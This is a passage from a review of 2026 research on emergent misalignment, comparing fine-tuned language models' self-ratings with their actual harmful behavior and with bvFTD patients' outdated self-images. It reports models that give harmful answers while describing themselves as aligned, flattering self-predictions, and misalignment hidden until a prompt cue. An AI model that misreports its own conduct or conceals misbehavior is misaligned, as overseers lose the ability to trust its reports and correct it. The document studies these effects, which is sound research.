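| Trivia | Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness of answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

After the good training, the trivia models described themselves as nearly harmless, but their worst answers were still fairly harmful. This gap appeared mainly in the two smaller models. In the largest, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

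The two studies' results also agree more than their conclusions do. Both studies used the same self-rating method, and the average of 0.36 for GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code falls within the range for Qwen's inverted personas. However, the GPT-4.1 models rated their harmfulness, while the Qwen models rated their misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues interpreted a rise of this size as self-awareness. Weckauff and colleagues added the choice between two AIs, which made a similar rise look like a failure of self-awareness.

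Some of that rise may be noise. The self-rating combines four kinds of question, and on two of them the researchers scored an ambiguous reply as 0.5. Models trained on code often gave irrelevant replies, such as programming instructions. Such replies could move a model's self-rating from 0.04 toward 0.5 even if the model had no information about its own conduct. They can't explain the self-ratings of the largest trivia model, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 on the six traits.

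### Changing how a model identifies itself

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, changed how models identify themselves and measured the effect on their conduct. They first asked misaligned versions of three models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most versions gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code usually still identified itself correctly, but its answers became unstable when the researchers told it to reply as a line of Python code.

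*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common ways of preventing or treating emergent misalignment can leave it hidden until a particular cue appears in the prompt. A model's self-description may therefore be correct only in the setting where someone asks for it.

Tagade and colleagues then trained models to pick out their own summaries of news articles from summaries by another model. In a misaligned GPT-4.1, this reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to almost its original level. But training on correct medical advice, correct financial advice or general knowledge worked about as well, so the recovery depended little on self-recognition.

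Prevention gave more distinctive results. When GPT-4.1 had the extra training before the bad training, self-recognition was the only kind that reduced all four measures of misalignment. The researchers also tried the reverse, rewarding models for random answers about which summary was theirs. This made misalignment worse in the two open models they could test. (OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions.)

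They conclude that emergent misalignment is a breakdown of the model's good character rather than the adoption of a coherent bad one. The experiment with random answers supports this less strongly than it seems to, because about half of those answers were false. Vaugrante and colleagues had already found that training on false trivia answers causes misalignment. A better comparison would use random answers to questions unrelated to the model itself.

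### Inner access or a consistent role

If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice calls itself misaligned, it might have information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks, which researchers call privileged access. Or it might be playing a character that would describe itself that way.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the theory behind the second explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In this theory, each example in later training is evidence about which of the many characters from pretraining the assistant is. Training examples that contain bad medical advice make a malicious character more likely. When someone then asks the assistant about its values, the model can write that character's reply without examining itself, as a novelist can write a murderer's confession.

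Weckauff and colleagues think this could explain the coherent personas. It explains the inverted personas less well, although people who do harm and think well of themselves are also common in fiction. A theory that fits either result needs to predict which training data will produce which kind of persona.

"Playing a character" can involve more than a superficial change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measured how far a Llama model's internal representations of certain false claims shifted toward those of true ones. The shift was 0.05 after training on a historical persona and 0.28 after training that caused emergent misalignment. The misaligned model also defended its false claims 56 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the historical persona. These claims were not about the model itself, so the result doesn't show that its self-descriptions are accurate.

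One test of privileged access is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does with the same information. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict their own behavior and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped more in predicting their behavior than explanations by other models, even stronger ones.

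*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a broader study, supports a more ordinary explanation. It compared what models said they would do with what they did on nine tests, such as whether they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behavior slightly better, at 0.28. Asking the models about themselves mainly made their predictions more flattering. On tests of harmful behavior, their estimates were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

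The best evidence for some inner access comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much noise and price mattered in a washing machine. The model saw only which choices were right, never the preferences themselves. The researchers later asked it to put numbers on them:

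| Stage of training | Match between choices and hidden preferences | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's behavior changed well before it could describe the change. Atkinson and colleagues then trained small additions to the early and late versions and compared the parts of those additions that contributed to choosing with the parts that contributed to reporting. The overlap was larger in the versions that reported accurately (0.34 against 0.08), which suggests that their reports drew on some of the same information as their choices. But the preferences were simple and belonged to fictional characters, so a model might not be able to report a change in its own honesty or kindness in the same way.

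A model may also contain information that it doesn't report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model known behaviors, then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make the copies describe those behaviors. Without the adapter, Qwen models named their learned behavior less than 10 percent of the time. With it, the largest model tested (14 billion weights) did so 77 percent of the time, even for behaviors absent from the adapter's training. This resembles the way a category cue helps a patient recall a word. But Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that when such adapters missed a behavior, they consistently reported a wrong one.

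In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model with privileged access to its own states would not be introspecting in a strong sense unless it also represented those states as its own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would often be right without representing any state as its own.

For emergently misaligned models, playing a character is currently the simpler explanation, because it doesn't require an ability that researchers have had trouble demonstrating. Another experiment by Weckauff and colleagues shows how easily self-description can change without a similar change in behavior. They trained models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious, then on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, but gave harmful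 answers about as often.

### How far the comparison with patients goes

The models that do harm and call themselves aligned resemble the patients Rankin and colleagues studied, whose self-ratings were often closer to their earlier personality than to their current one. The models' self-ratings had moved part of the way toward their changed character, but the patients' self-ratings had also done so on some traits, such as assurance.

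More importantly, a patient's outdated self-image describes the particular person they used to be, faults included, so relatives' memories can help researchers tell it from flattery. When a language model says "I am aligned" after its character has changed, the answer accurately describes the original model, but it is also flattering and standard for an AI assistant. Researchers therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the model is describing its earlier self.

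The reasons for the error are probably different too. Many people with bvFTD remember recent events but don't seem to care enough about their failures to revise their self-image, whereas a model usually has no record of past conversations to learn from. Weckauff and colleagues showed models some of the models' own answers and asked them to predict the harmfulness scores. Seeing the answers improved the predictions only modestly, much as feedback failed to correct the self-assessments of people with bvFTD. But the models made similar errors when rating other models' answers, so the problem was not specific to judging themselves.

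Blandfort and Pawar produced the closest match to an outdated self-image when they fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behavior. The training taught the models to predict that behavior but also changed it. The Llama model's behavior changed most, and the researchers concluded that the model was partly describing its earlier behavior. The likeness is limited because the same training that taught the model this description also made it outdated.

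For a clearer test, researchers could give a model an unusual but harmless trait, such as a strong preference for old-fashioned spelling, and check that it reports the trait. They could then train the trait away and ask again. If the model still claimed the preference, it would be describing its earlier self. If it described an ordinary AI assistant, the answer would be harder to interpret, because it could be either an accurate update or the standard reply.
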